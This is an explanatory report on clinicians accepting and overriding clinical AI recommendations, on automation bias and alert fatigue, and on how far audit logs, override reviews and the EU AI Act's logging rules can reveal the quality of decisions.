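# Clinician overrides of AI recommendations, automation bias, and what audit logs reveal about decision quality

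## Recommendations, overrides and automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about particular patients. The advice may be a drug warning, a score for the risk of a complication, a mark on an X-ray or a draft reply to a patient's message. Older systems apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in earlier patients' records. In most settings a human still decides. According to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, clinicians who used to compose diagnoses and messages from scratch now review what software produces and accept, reject or revise it.

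Many systems record whether clinicians accept or override their recommendations. Acceptance means the clinician acted as the system recommended, with or without thinking about it. An override means the clinician saw the recommendation and did something else. Neither response alone shows whether the decision was good. An override may correct a software error or introduce a human one. An acceptance may reflect careful agreement or automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, so that the clinician misses or discounts contrary evidence.

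### A sepsis alert in an emergency room

Many hospitals use software to look for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because early treatment is important. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the ambulance report, a sepsis flag appeared in the electronic system. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as hospital protocol required.

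Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, citing the alert, told him to go ahead anyway. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said it regards AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgement.

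The software only flagged possible sepsis, and nobody in the story disputed that flag. The protocol turned it into an order for fluids, which a nurse and a physician overrode. Three people responded to the flag in different ways, and a log with room for one response per alert could record only one of those responses. The dopamine averted what Hart believed could have become a life-threatening complication. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and nobody can observe what the fluids would have done to her.

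Accounts even differ on which treatment the patient received. An earlier news article, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the patient received a slow infusion of intravenous fluids after the physician intervened. If so, the staff adjusted the recommended treatment rather than replacing it, as they did in the dopamine version.

### What counts as an override

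*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for training clinical AI on clinicians' responses, distinguishes between accepting, modifying and rejecting a recommendation. A clinician who accepts a recommendation carries it out unchanged. One who modifies it takes a different but related action, such as giving the recommended drug at a lower dose. One who rejects it does something else, which may be unrelated to the recommendation. "Override" covers both modification and rejection, so it can describe anything from a small change of dose to a complete refusal.

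Their ideal record of one interaction includes the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's action and identity, the clinic's payment contract, and the patient's later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. They include the contract because financial incentives can lead clinicians to override recommendations. A clinic paid per visit has a reason to refer a patient to a specialist when a clinic paid for results would start treatment itself.

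Overriding also works differently for different kinds of advice. An interruptive drug alert is a pop-up that halts the prescriber's work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated prescribing system in which the alert appears after the user enters a prescription. It shows the type of problem and the details, and the prescriber must either remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert. The clinician has therefore committed to a plan before the advice arrives, and overriding the alert means keeping that plan. The original order also gives some indication of unaided judgement, meaning what the same clinician would have decided on the same case without seeing the recommendation. This indication is imperfect because someone who expects the software to catch mistakes may enter orders less carefully.

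Software that marks findings on an image works differently. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines one example at length, computer-aided detection for breast screening. The software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and the radiologist or other reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The designers intended the marks only to draw the reader's attention, not to carry diagnostic weight. A reader who judges a marked spot harmless has in a sense overridden the software, but the recall decision depends on the whole examination, and she may still recall the patient because of something the software didn't mark.

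Risk scores are even further from a specific instruction. A high probability of sepsis does not specify a treatment, so whether someone has overridden it depends on what the hospital expects staff to do at that score. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that prompts providers for an explicit response, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). After an alert, the physician or other provider can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. A pause is not clearly an acceptance or an override. TREWS also separates evaluating the patient from ordering treatment, which the Nevada protocol combined. When clinicians disagree with a score, they often have information that the software lacks. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," an emergency physician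 told Henry and colleagues. A catheter that a nurse notices at the bedside may be one example.

With a drafted message, the software's text appears before the clinician has written anything. Overriding it may mean deleting the draft, rewriting it or correcting one wrong dose, and someone has to decide whether minor edits, such as punctuation changes, count as overrides. Inattention also has the opposite effect from the one it has with drug alerts. A hurried doctor overrides an alert by clicking past it but accepts a draft by sending it unread, in both cases with little judgement about the patient.

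### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated much of the work of flying to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask whether the automation was creating new errors. Alberdi and colleagues credit Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers with introducing the term in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Two years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot or doctor takes a mental shortcut, relying on the machine's output instead of carefully seeking out and weighing information.

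In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research programme, Skitka separates two kinds of error. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive or warning that is wrong, either without checking it against other information or despite having contradictory information in front of them. Omission errors happen when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

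The terms "commission error" and "omission error" can mislead in medicine because they describe how a person's decision relates to the software's output and have little to do with whether the person did anything. Lyell and colleagues apply them to prescribing. A doctor who withholds a safe drug that the patient needs because of a false alert makes a commission error, despite prescribing nothing. If no alert appears and the doctor prescribes a dangerous drug that a check would have caught, the doctor makes an omission error, despite having acted.

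Skitka's report listed medical diagnosis among the fields that were automating in the same way as aviation, and studies of mammography, electrocardiograms and prescribing followed. The definition of automation bias has tended to narrow in medicine. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Health Education England's guidance for NHS staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, describes it as accepting an AI recommendation uncritically. Both definitions centre on errors of commission, although the NHS guidance also warns that staff under pressure may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. Such errors of omission, the other half of the original idea, matter for anyone who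 works with logs, because when the software raises no flag there is no recommendation to accept or override, and so no response to record.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, whatever the reason. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance, but a clinician can also check a wrong recommendation thoroughly and still accept it because the case is hard. A clinician who never checks the software's advice shows automation bias even when the advice is correct and no error results.

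Alberdi and colleagues object to the common use of "over-reliance" because it suggests a lazy or credulous operator and so leads managers to see training as the remedy. They describe other ways the same mistake can happen. False prompts take time to explain away, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader who would normally recall a patient on a faint suspicion may hold back because the software's prompts are still to come. In both cases, the reader may do worse with the tool than without it, even without trusting it very much. Other researchers cited by Alberdi and colleagues argue that people under heavy workload knowingly depend on imperfect tools to save attention for other tasks.

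Automation bias is related to complacency, which AHRQ defines as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. Complacency refers to poor monitoring, while automation bias refers to how people weigh and use the output. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

### Alert fatigue and justified trust

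Alert fatigue instead leads to under-reliance when clinicians ignore alerts that are right. Health Education England describes it as ignoring alerts because too many earlier ones were wrong, or seemed to be. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the example of one major health system where staff left most alerts from the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model unacknowledged in 2023. Fatigue builds up with exposure, unlike what the NHS guidance calls aversion bias, a general scepticism about AI that persists despite good evidence for the tool. It also differs from rejection bias, in which a clinician dismisses a recommendation without due consideration because it contradicts their intuition.

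A prescriber can have alert fatigue and automation bias at the same time. After seeing hundreds of pointless warnings, she clicks through new ones, and she assumes that an order without a warning must be safe. In both cases she relies on habit instead of checking, but an audit log would record only the warnings she dismissed.

Frequent acceptance is not evidence of bias either. If a tool is right in 98 cases out of 100 and the clinician has no quick way to tell which two are wrong, rejecting ten recommendations at random would, on average, discard 9.8 correct ones and catch only 0.2 wrong ones, so accepting all 100 is the better policy. Alberdi and colleagues explain that trust is appropriate when it matches the tool's reliability, so doubting a dependable system is a failure just as believing a poor one is. Sánchez describes well-judged reliance within a single case. The clinician works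 out some possible diagnoses alone, then weighs the software's answer with everything else known about the patient and looks into any conflict between them. When reliance is poorly calibrated, the output anchors the clinician's thinking, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these patterns as the ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two types of doctor.

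Singh and colleagues use an example to show how little a clinician's response reveals about whether they evaluated a recommendation or agreed with it. They imagine three clinicians who are each advised to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospitalisation less likely. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A clinician early in her career accepts 95% of recommendations without critical evaluation, and accepts this one the same way. A nurse practitioner believes the evidence for the drug but has never started a patient on it alone, so he overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A simple count gives two votes for the recommendation and one against, so it treats the two acceptances as equivalent and counts the nurse practitioner as disagreeing, although he agreed.

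### What hospitals do with the responses

A recorded response has three main uses. The first is audit. After an injury or a complaint, investigators want to know what the software displayed, who saw it and what that person did. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received the first claims that cite AI as a possible factor. Clinicians interviewed by Health Education England suggested keeping the clinician's initial assessment, the AI's prediction and the final decision together, so that investigators could follow the whole sequence.

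The same file can support clinical review, in which other clinicians examine the patient's record and judge whether the information available at the time justified an override. This takes more work than audit because the reviewers need the notes, test results and history that informed the response. They may also not know what the clinician saw at the bedside but did not write down.

The remaining use is training, in which developers can feed responses back into the system so that its future recommendations move towards what clinicians preferred. Singh and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, except that here the rater is a medical expert and the patient's later health can be observed. The method depends heavily on the quality of the responses, because a model trained on reflexive clicks will learn to reproduce that habit.

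Each of these uses raises the question of how much a record of acceptances and overrides can reveal about whether the decisions were good. Some people would keep the record only for accountability. Others want clinicians to review overrides routinely, and others want developers to train software on them. Still others think hospitals must measure the quality of decisions separately, through trials and through judgements that clinicians make before they see the software's advice. Which of them is right depends largely on who tends to be correct when clinician and software disagree, how often clinicians accept wrong advice, and whether people decide differently when they know the system is recording their response.

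## What a log of acceptances and overrides can and cannot show

When a clinician accepts or overrides a recommendation, the software usually records only a few facts. Under CDS Hooks, a standard from the health data standards organisation HL7, decision support software sends its advice to the patient-record system as "cards" that appear on the clinician's screen. After the clinician responds, the record system can send back the card's identifier, an outcome of "accepted" or "overridden", and the time of the response. An acceptance also lists the suggestions that the clinician took up. An override can include a reason, such as "Patient refused", and a typed comment. If the clinician never touches the card, the record system sends nothing, partly because the clinician may still act on it later.

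US certification rules for health record software set a similar minimum. As of May 2025, the government's text, *Decision support interventions* (2025), required software to be able to export the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. An official guide, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), applies this requirement to "evidence-based" interventions, which the rules separate from predictive models.

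*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much fuller record called MedLog. It creates an entry every time a model runs, even if nobody responds, and adds to the entry as more information arrives. Each entry identifies the model, the patient and whoever called the model. It also holds the input data, the output meant for users, their feedback and, where possible, what happened to the patient. The table below combines the fields from CDS Hooks, the US rules and MedLog that bear most on overrides. It adds a field for whether the output appeared on the clinician's screen, which none of the three lists separately.

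| Field | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Finding the patient's notes and later results | What staff saw at the bedside but did not write down |
| Model version | Telling a change in the software from a change in the staff | Whether the new version is better |
| Output | Reconstructing the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Whether shown | Telling ignored advice from advice that never appeared | Whether anyone read it |
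| User | Comparing clinicians or departments | Whether they had similar patients |
| Response | Counting acceptances and overrides | How much thought went into them |
| Time | Putting events in order and spotting sudden changes | How long the clinician spent on the case |
| Reason | Sorting overrides into types | Whether the clinician picked the true reason or the quickest one |

After an injury, an investigator can use these fields to work out what the software advised and what the staff did next. The display field matters because CDS Hooks lets some software actions take effect without anyone's approval, and some cards can open another program without first appearing on the screen. An investigator who assumes that every recommendation was displayed could blame a clinician for ignoring advice they never saw.

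### Patterns that logs reveal

A log can be useful even when it doesn't record whether any decision was right. Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in several hospitals, including the University Hospital of Bern, where they used it in the intensive care unit to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the log confirmed this. Across 212 admissions, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside, and these alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending these early alarms to physicians.

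The Bern log also revealed a fault that clinicians could not see at the bedside. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 when their last laboratory test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A falling score could therefore have reassured a clinician when it only reflected old data. A log limited to acceptances and overrides would not have shown this problem, because a low score sets off no alarm for clinicians to accept or override.

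After an alarm for failing circulation, staff ordered a test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation, within four hours in 74% of cases, compared with 60% in comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted those tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same decline that set off the alarms. Noori and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

A similar difficulty arose in a trial at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model used signals from wearable sensors to predict whether tetanus was getting worse. The log marked an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Clinicians ignored more alerts in the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue or uncertainty about what the alerts meant may explain this, but clinicians may also have already seen how ill these patients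 were, in which case ignoring the alerts did the patients no harm.

### What is missing from the log

To judge a decision, a reviewer needs to know the right answer for the case. The log contains the software's answer and the clinician's, and neither can be used to check the other. Later events sometimes help show which was right. For one tetanus patient in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues compared the alerts with the course of the disease. Clinicians had confirmed eight alerts as signs of the most severe grade. They had dismissed or doubted five more that came within six hours before the patient reached that grade, and another 20 were false alarms. Without the later diagnosis, those five dismissals would have looked as justified as the dismissals of the 20 false alarms. MedLog has a field for such outcomes, but Noori and colleagues warn that the link between advice and outcome is often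 delayed or indirect, and that the relevant data may be in another system.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that in real use, people observe only the outcome of the option they chose. If a doctor overrides advice to operate and the patient recovers, nobody learns how the operation would have gone. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem.

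The log also doesn't show what the clinician would have decided without the software. This matters more for working out what the software contributed to a decision than for judging whether the decision was right.

### Two clinics with the same log

An example shows how much can depend on the right answers, which the log lacks. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each clinic overrides 100 of the 1,000. Every case has only two possible actions, one right and one wrong, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

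| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right advice overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 180 |

Both logs show 900 acceptances and 100 overrides. Each clinic would have made 100 wrong decisions if it had followed the software every time. Compared with that, Clinic A's staff prevented 60 errors overall, while Clinic B's added 80.

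The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the share that clinicians override, and *x* the share of all cases in which they override wrong advice. Wrong decisions come from wrong advice that clinicians accepted, which makes up *e* − *x* of all cases, and from right advice that they overrode, which makes up *r* − *x*. Adding the two gives:

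**decision error = *e* + *r* − 2*x***

For Clinic A this is 10% + 10% − 16% = 4%, and for Clinic B it is 10% + 10% − 2% = 18%. A log gives *r*, and a separate test of the software may give *e*, but neither gives *x*.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the same relationship in terms of accuracy. In one of their examples, software is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven out of ten. The person's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which three recommendations they override. If the software is right 90% of the time and the person follows it 90% of the time, as in the two clinics, accuracy can range from 80% to 100%.

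If clinicians overrode 100 of the 1,000 recommendations at random, they would on average override 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Clinic B's overrides had exactly this split, so its staff showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. Yet its log looks the same as that of a clinic whose staff caught four-fifths of the software's mistakes.

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are justified, because each one either removes an error or adds one. If clinicians override more than twice as many recommendations as are wrong, they must make more errors than the software would alone, even if they catch all of its mistakes. For example, if the software is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians override 12% of its recommendations, at least seven of every 100 decisions are wrong. A hospital that knows how accurate the software is on its own patients would need only its override rate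 to draw this conclusion.

Real decisions often have more than two options, so overriding wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right decision. A doctor may reject one wrong drug and prescribe another, which means more errors than the formula predicts. Overrides can also be partial. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments from a grid that combined amounts of fluid with doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A choice counted as "adjacent" if it was at most one space away from a treatment the AI had mentioned. In one version of the experiment, participants moved to adjacent treatments selectively, depending on whether the advice was good or poor, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. With another form of advice, they were less able to tell good from poor and tended to fall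 back on the treatments the AI had mentioned. A log with only "accepted" and "overridden" would record an adjacent treatment as an override, even though the advice had shaped it.

### Reviewing only the overrides

Chart review can provide some of the missing information. If reviewers correctly judge all 100 overrides at each clinic, they will find 80 appropriate overrides at Clinic A and 10 at Clinic B. This shows that Clinic A's staff made fewer errors than the software would have made alone, while Clinic B's staff made more. Reviewers don't need to know the software's error rate, *e*, to reach this conclusion, because the difference between the clinicians' error rate and the software's is *r* − 2*x*, which doesn't depend on *e*.

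Reviewing only the overrides doesn't show the total number of errors. A hypothetical Clinic C also gets 1,000 recommendations and overrides 100, of which reviewers judge 80 appropriate, but its software is wrong 300 times instead of 100. Its staff accept 220 wrong recommendations and override 20 correct ones, so 240 of their decisions are wrong, compared with 40 at Clinic A. Both clinics score 80% on override review, which correctly shows that the staff at each prevented a net 60 errors but misses the wrong recommendations that Clinic C accepted.

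This is a serious weakness when looking for automation bias, because an override review examines only cases where clinicians did not follow the software. Reviewing a random sample of acceptances would correct it. In a sample of 100, reviewers would expect to find about two wrong acceptances at Clinic A and 24 at Clinic C. The obstacle is the extra work. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study of 16 radiologists, found that periodic manual review was a popular way to monitor AI, but few departments had robust monitoring of any kind and participants complained of a lack of resources.

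### Wrong acceptances and automation bias

Suppose a hospital establishes the right answer for every case and finds that Clinic B accepted 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations. It still can't tell whether automation bias was the cause, because it doesn't know what the clinicians would have decided without the AI.

Suppose clinicians accept 90 of 100 wrong recommendations and override the other 10. The cases may have been hard, so that the clinicians would have been right in only 15 without the software, and it misled them in five of those. Or the cases may have been easy, so that they would have been right in 90, and the software misled them in 80. The hospital's records would be identical, so on their own they can't show how often the software misled clinicians.

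Experiments confirm that people often agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. One group never saw the AI's recommendations but still sometimes gave the same wrong answers as the AI, and the study treats the rate at which this happened as the natural rate of agreement. One group that did see the recommendations agreed with the wrong ones less often than that, so it would have been a mistake to count every wrong acceptance in that group as automation bias.

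For this reason, researchers who study reliance usually ask people to decide before they see the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. The framework leaves reliance undefined when the two agree, because following the AI and ignoring it lead to the same action.

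von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two measures that build on this idea. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which they kept their answer. A perfect user would score 100% on both. In the two versions of Clinic B, relative self-reliance would be 10 out of 15, or 67%, if the cases were hard, and 10 out of 90, or 11%, if they were easy. So these measures separate two situations that the log, even with every right answer added, can't.

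Researchers do not agree on how to measure over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, as this report does. Most of the others counted it only if the person's own first answer had been right. Studies using different definitions could therefore report very different rates of over-reliance from the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis also argue that two popular measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, do not show whether the reliance was appropriate. These are the measures a hospital can most easily get from a log. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or other novices, so the methods are better tested than any conclusion about doctors.

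Some clinical logs could record a first answer as well. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that examines prostate biopsies, recommends noting whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people make no separate judgement before the AI's advice arrives, and that people who commit to an answer may then cling to it. Von Felten and colleagues asked participants to diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing AI advice, and noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers people gave before the advice appeared. The first answers of a clinician who has used a tool for a year may therefore already reflect the tool's tendencies.

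Even a switch from a right answer to a wrong one shows only that the advice changed the decision, not that the clinician had automation bias. A clinician who is unsure, and who knows that the tool is usually better at this kind of case, may reasonably switch and still be wrong. To establish automation bias, researchers need to compare many such decisions with the tool's reliability.

### Rising agreement in a chest X-ray study

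Hospitals that have neither the right answers nor clinicians' unaided judgements might still track how agreement with the AI changes over time. If a radiologist agrees with the software a little more each month, perhaps she is checking it less. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at two large hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). FAMOS runs on a platform made by Newton's Tree, a company some of the authors are affiliated with. It tracks the quality of incoming images, the AI's outputs and how often readers agree with the AI.

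The study was a simulation with old chest X-rays, so no patient's care depended on it. Each trust provided four readers, two of whom reviewed the output of one commercial AI product while the other two reviewed a second product. Every reader judged 180 X-rays, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They could accept the AI's output, which meant agreeing with every finding, or reject it and choose one of three reasons: incorrect input data, incorrect results or a poor-quality result.

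The readers at the first site were experienced reporting radiographers, who are trained to interpret X-rays but are not doctors. Their agreement started at about 72% and stayed roughly flat. The estimated change in the log-odds of agreement was −0.010 per session, which could easily be due to chance (P = .721). The readers at the second site were senior trainee radiologists. Their agreement started at about 70% and rose, with the log-odds increasing by an estimated 0.074 per session (P = .020; 95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.137). For a typical reader, that corresponds to an increase from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

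Luis and colleagues then made a cumulative sum chart for each reader, which keeps a running total of how far the reader's agreement is above or below the expected rate. A total that crosses a control limit signals a lasting change that is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the eight readers' totals crossed a limit. At the second site, one reader's total rose towards the upper limit, another's drifted downwards, and the other two showed no sustained trend.

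The rise at the second site is therefore weak evidence of a general change in behaviour. The regression allowed each reader a different starting level but estimated one trend for all four, and the charts suggest that the readers were changing in different directions. Luis and colleagues also did not sort the cases by difficulty. The study cannot show why the sites differed, because the radiographers worked in dedicated sessions while the trainees fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call shifts.

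Even if the rise was real, the study's design cannot distinguish automation bias from appropriate trust without knowing the right answers. The results section states this limitation, but the abstract describes the rise as "suggesting evolving automation bias". The trainees may have stopped checking, or they may have learned which of the AI's findings to believe. Every X-ray had an original radiology report, which the readers did not see. Comparing their responses with those reports would have given at least an imperfect indication of whether they were accepting more wrong findings or rejecting fewer right ones.

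The platform used in FAMOS kept raw data on images and AI outputs for only 30 days, and the second site's data were gone before the researchers tried to extract them. Complaints about medical care often arrive much later than 30 days, so a log kept that briefly may no longer exist when it is needed.

### Acceptance rates and review times

A very high acceptance rate is probably the most obvious warning sign in a log. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a study of decision support in industry, notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate. It lists several definitions of excessive reliance, the simplest of which compares the acceptance rate with the system's accuracy. If clinicians accept 97% of recommendations and only 90% are right, they must have accepted wrong advice in at least 7% of cases. That doesn't make the clinicians careless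 if they had no way to tell which recommendations were wrong. The test also misses Clinic B, whose 90% acceptance rate matches its software's accuracy.

A better measure of judgement compares how often people accept wrong recommendations with how often they accept right ones. For example, a clinic that accepts 98% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice is telling them apart, while a clinic that accepts 90% of each is not. But a hospital needs to know the right answers to calculate this. The most demanding test that Figliè and colleagues describe also requires knowing what people would have decided without the AI. It compares how often they give up right answers for wrong advice with how often they give up wrong answers for right advice.

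When clinicians accept nearly every recommendation, their error rate must be close to the software's own. By the formula above, the two rates can't differ by more than the share of recommendations that clinicians override. A department that overrides 1% of recommendations will have an error rate within one percentage point of the software's, however carefully its staff review them. If the hospital approved the tool on the understanding that clinicians would catch its mistakes, such a low override rate should worry it, unless the tool makes very few mistakes.

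Sudden changes are also worth investigating. If one department's acceptance rate jumps from 80% to 95% in a week, reviewers can check the model version field for an update and the case records for a change in the patients. If neither explains the jump, a manager has good reason to ask the staff what happened. This uses the log only to decide where to investigate, as Luis and colleagues suggest doing with trends in agreement.

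Review time seems to offer more direct evidence of attention, but many logs can't measure it. The CDS Hooks message gives the time of the response but has no field for when the card appeared. Even when a log has both times, the gap between them may be misleading. A doctor may need only two seconds to dismiss a warning about a problem she has already considered, while another may leave a recommendation open for ten minutes while answering the phone. Short times are most informative when the task can't be done properly in less than a certain time. For example, a clinician who approves a page-long draft in two seconds has not read it, unless they had opened it earlier.

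Timing data can expose cursory sign-off. In the best-known case, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for, and the doctors then signed the denials. Cigna disputed the reporting. An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to open a patient's file, which is strong evidence that the doctors were not reviewing most of these cases individually. The average does not show how many of the denials were wrong, which someone could find out only by reading the claims. If the software's matching was accurate, many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules.

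## The case for logging overrides for audit only

Because acceptances and overrides reveal so little about whether decisions were good, a hospital might reasonably keep records of them only as evidence. Under audit-only logging, the software records each recommendation and response, and staff consult the log when they have a specific reason, such as an injury, a complaint or a regulator's request. Nobody routinely judges whether the overrides were justified, and developers don't train the software on them.

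Many hospitals probably log overrides for audit only without having decided to. They buy software that keeps a log and never assign anyone to read it. The radiologists interviewed about monitoring AI described something similar. This default doesn't justify the practice. There is a serious argument for it, but it has to be put together from the duties that lawmakers impose and the reasons that regulators and software companies give for related rules.

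### Reasons to leave overrides unjudged

When a clinician reasons without software, an identified, licensed person answers for the decision, but decision support spreads responsibility across the developer, the hospital and the user, as Sánchez points out. A log helps to establish afterwards who was responsible. It needs to be complete and unaltered, which is easier if staff and managers have no stake in what it shows. Once a hospital ranks departments by their override rates, staff have a motive to record whichever reason attracts the least attention, and managers have a motive to redefine what counts as an override. Both would make the log less reliable for an investigator who opens it two years later.

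Audit-only logging also lets clinicians keep their discretion. Suppose a hospital demands an explanation from anyone who overrides more than 15% of alerts in a month. If a doctor is at 14.9% on the last day and sees an alert she thinks is wrong, she has a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the patient. Under audit-only logging, she would answer for her decision as she would for any other, if something went wrong.

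The scores would often be too imprecise to use anyway, and a hospital that never calculates them can't mistake them for a measure of quality. If reviewers examine 20 of one doctor's overrides and judge 14 appropriate, her score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. A colleague with 17 out of 20 scores 85%, with an interval from about 62% to 97%. The difference could easily be chance, and neither score covers the wrong recommendations the doctors accepted.

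Reviewing charts also takes clinicians away from patients. If a hospital had 2,000 overrides a week and each took six minutes to review, the work would occupy five clinicians full time, or 200 hours a week. Software companies have made a related complaint about US rules that require them to describe how their decision tools work. ASTP/ONC (2025), the federal office that sets standards for health-record software, says the companies reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with these descriptions. The companies wanted the requirement removed, but their point about time is believable given how busy wards can be.

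The last two reasons are much weaker if the hospital reads only a sample and doesn't score individuals. Reviewing fifty overrides a week would take five hours. After eight weeks the hospital would have 400 judgements, enough to estimate its overall share of appropriate overrides to within about five percentage points. Imprecision and the time required are good reasons not to grade each doctor or examine every override, but they don't justify skipping review entirely.

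### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

A hospital might also keep logs for audit only because the law requires little more. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act then places duties on the developer (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). The articles below are the most relevant to overrides.

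| Article | Who must act | Duty | Record or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Record |
| 14 | Developer | Design it so that people can oversee it and override its output | Neither |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Record |
| 26 | Hospital | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Record |
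| 26 | Hospital | Assign competent people to oversee the system | Neither |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitor how the system works and report risks | Review of the system |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Review of the system |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically mention the user's response. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A medical device that logs its outputs but not clinicians' overrides might therefore meet the requirement.

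Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. The developer must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and can disregard or reverse its output. These requirements cover what a clinician can do at the moment of decision, and don't require anyone to check later whether she did it well. Articles 26 and 72 require somebody to examine how the software performs, and a developer may want override data for that purpose, but neither article requires clinicians to judge whether individual overrides were justified.

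The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Six months is much longer than the FAMOS platform kept its raw data, but it is short given that a patient may take years to complain.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.

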